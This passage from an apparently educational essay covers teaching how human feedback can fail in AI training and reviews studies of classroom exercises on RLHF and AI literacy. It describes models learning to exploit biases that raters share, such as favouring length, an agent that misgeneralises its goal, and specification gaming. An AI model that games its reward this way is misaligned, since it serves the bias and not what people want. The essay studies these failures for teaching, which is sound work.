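The spurious feature is something that raters reward even though it doesn't improve an answer, such as length, and α is between 0 and 1. Extra raters with the same bias don't change α. The paper includes an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked accurate beforehand. Zhao warns that agreement among raters can hide a bias they share.

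Finally, better wording doesn't remove the problem, although students often think it would. It does help, as anyone who repairs a rule in the paper exercise will notice, but someone still has to apply the words, and a model can learn the wrong lesson even from a well-chosen goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward during training.

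### Whether the exercises work

There is little evidence that exercises like these improve understanding. The closest test found is *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 274 American adults either to watch a video about the history of AI or to spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, including a stage of RLHF. Those who played the model then rated their own AI knowledge at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video.

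That is a moderate difference in self-reported knowledge. One item was "I can explain how AI is trained", and people who have just finished a tutorial on training will naturally agree with that more than people who have watched a history video. No item covered why feedback might fail to capture what people want. In the RLHF stage, participants saw which of two answers the reward model ranked higher and had to select it, so they practised following a ranking without asking where it came from.

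Fan and colleagues also measured behaviour in simulated conversations with a persuasive chatbot. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for people who had played the role of the model. The effect only just reached statistical significance, and the gain in self-rated knowledge didn't explain it. The researchers didn't test whether any of these effects lasted.

Students may learn more from training a real model than from playing the part of one. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 first-year university students in Finland train a tiny language model in their web browsers as homework. Before and after, the students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%, and mentions of mistaken ideas, such as that a web search had failed,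 fell from 37 to 10.

Written explanations are better evidence than self-ratings, but the study had no control group. Some students may also have repeated what they saw on the screen, because the software indicates when a dataset is too small. The task didn't involve human feedback either, and a student who learns from it that bad output comes from too little data could even be more likely to think that adding raters fixes a bias the raters share.

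In research on broader AI courses, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot for a science task, and recommends measuring behaviour as well as asking students what they learned. Zhang and Lee (2021) had less success teaching neural networks in an earlier version of the MIT curriculum. They suggested that gains were limited partly because the topic got only 45 minutes of a 30-hour course, so an hour may be too short to teach human feedback. Zhang, Perry and Lee (2024) have since produced a tested questionnaire for middle schools, in *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory*, but it covers AI in general.

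AI safety courses mostly report how much people liked them. Participants in BlueDot Impact's course rated its core materials 4.35 out of 5 on average, and 74% attended the last session before the project phase. In Pisan (2026), *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, students play *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can, then write two or three pages about ideas such as specification gaming. Pisan explicitly makes no claims about what the students learned.

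A better test would be to assign classes at random to an exercise or an ordinary lesson. A few weeks later, the students would consider an unfamiliar case, such as a medical chatbot whose raters all favour confident answers, and say what training would do and whether doubling the number of raters would help.
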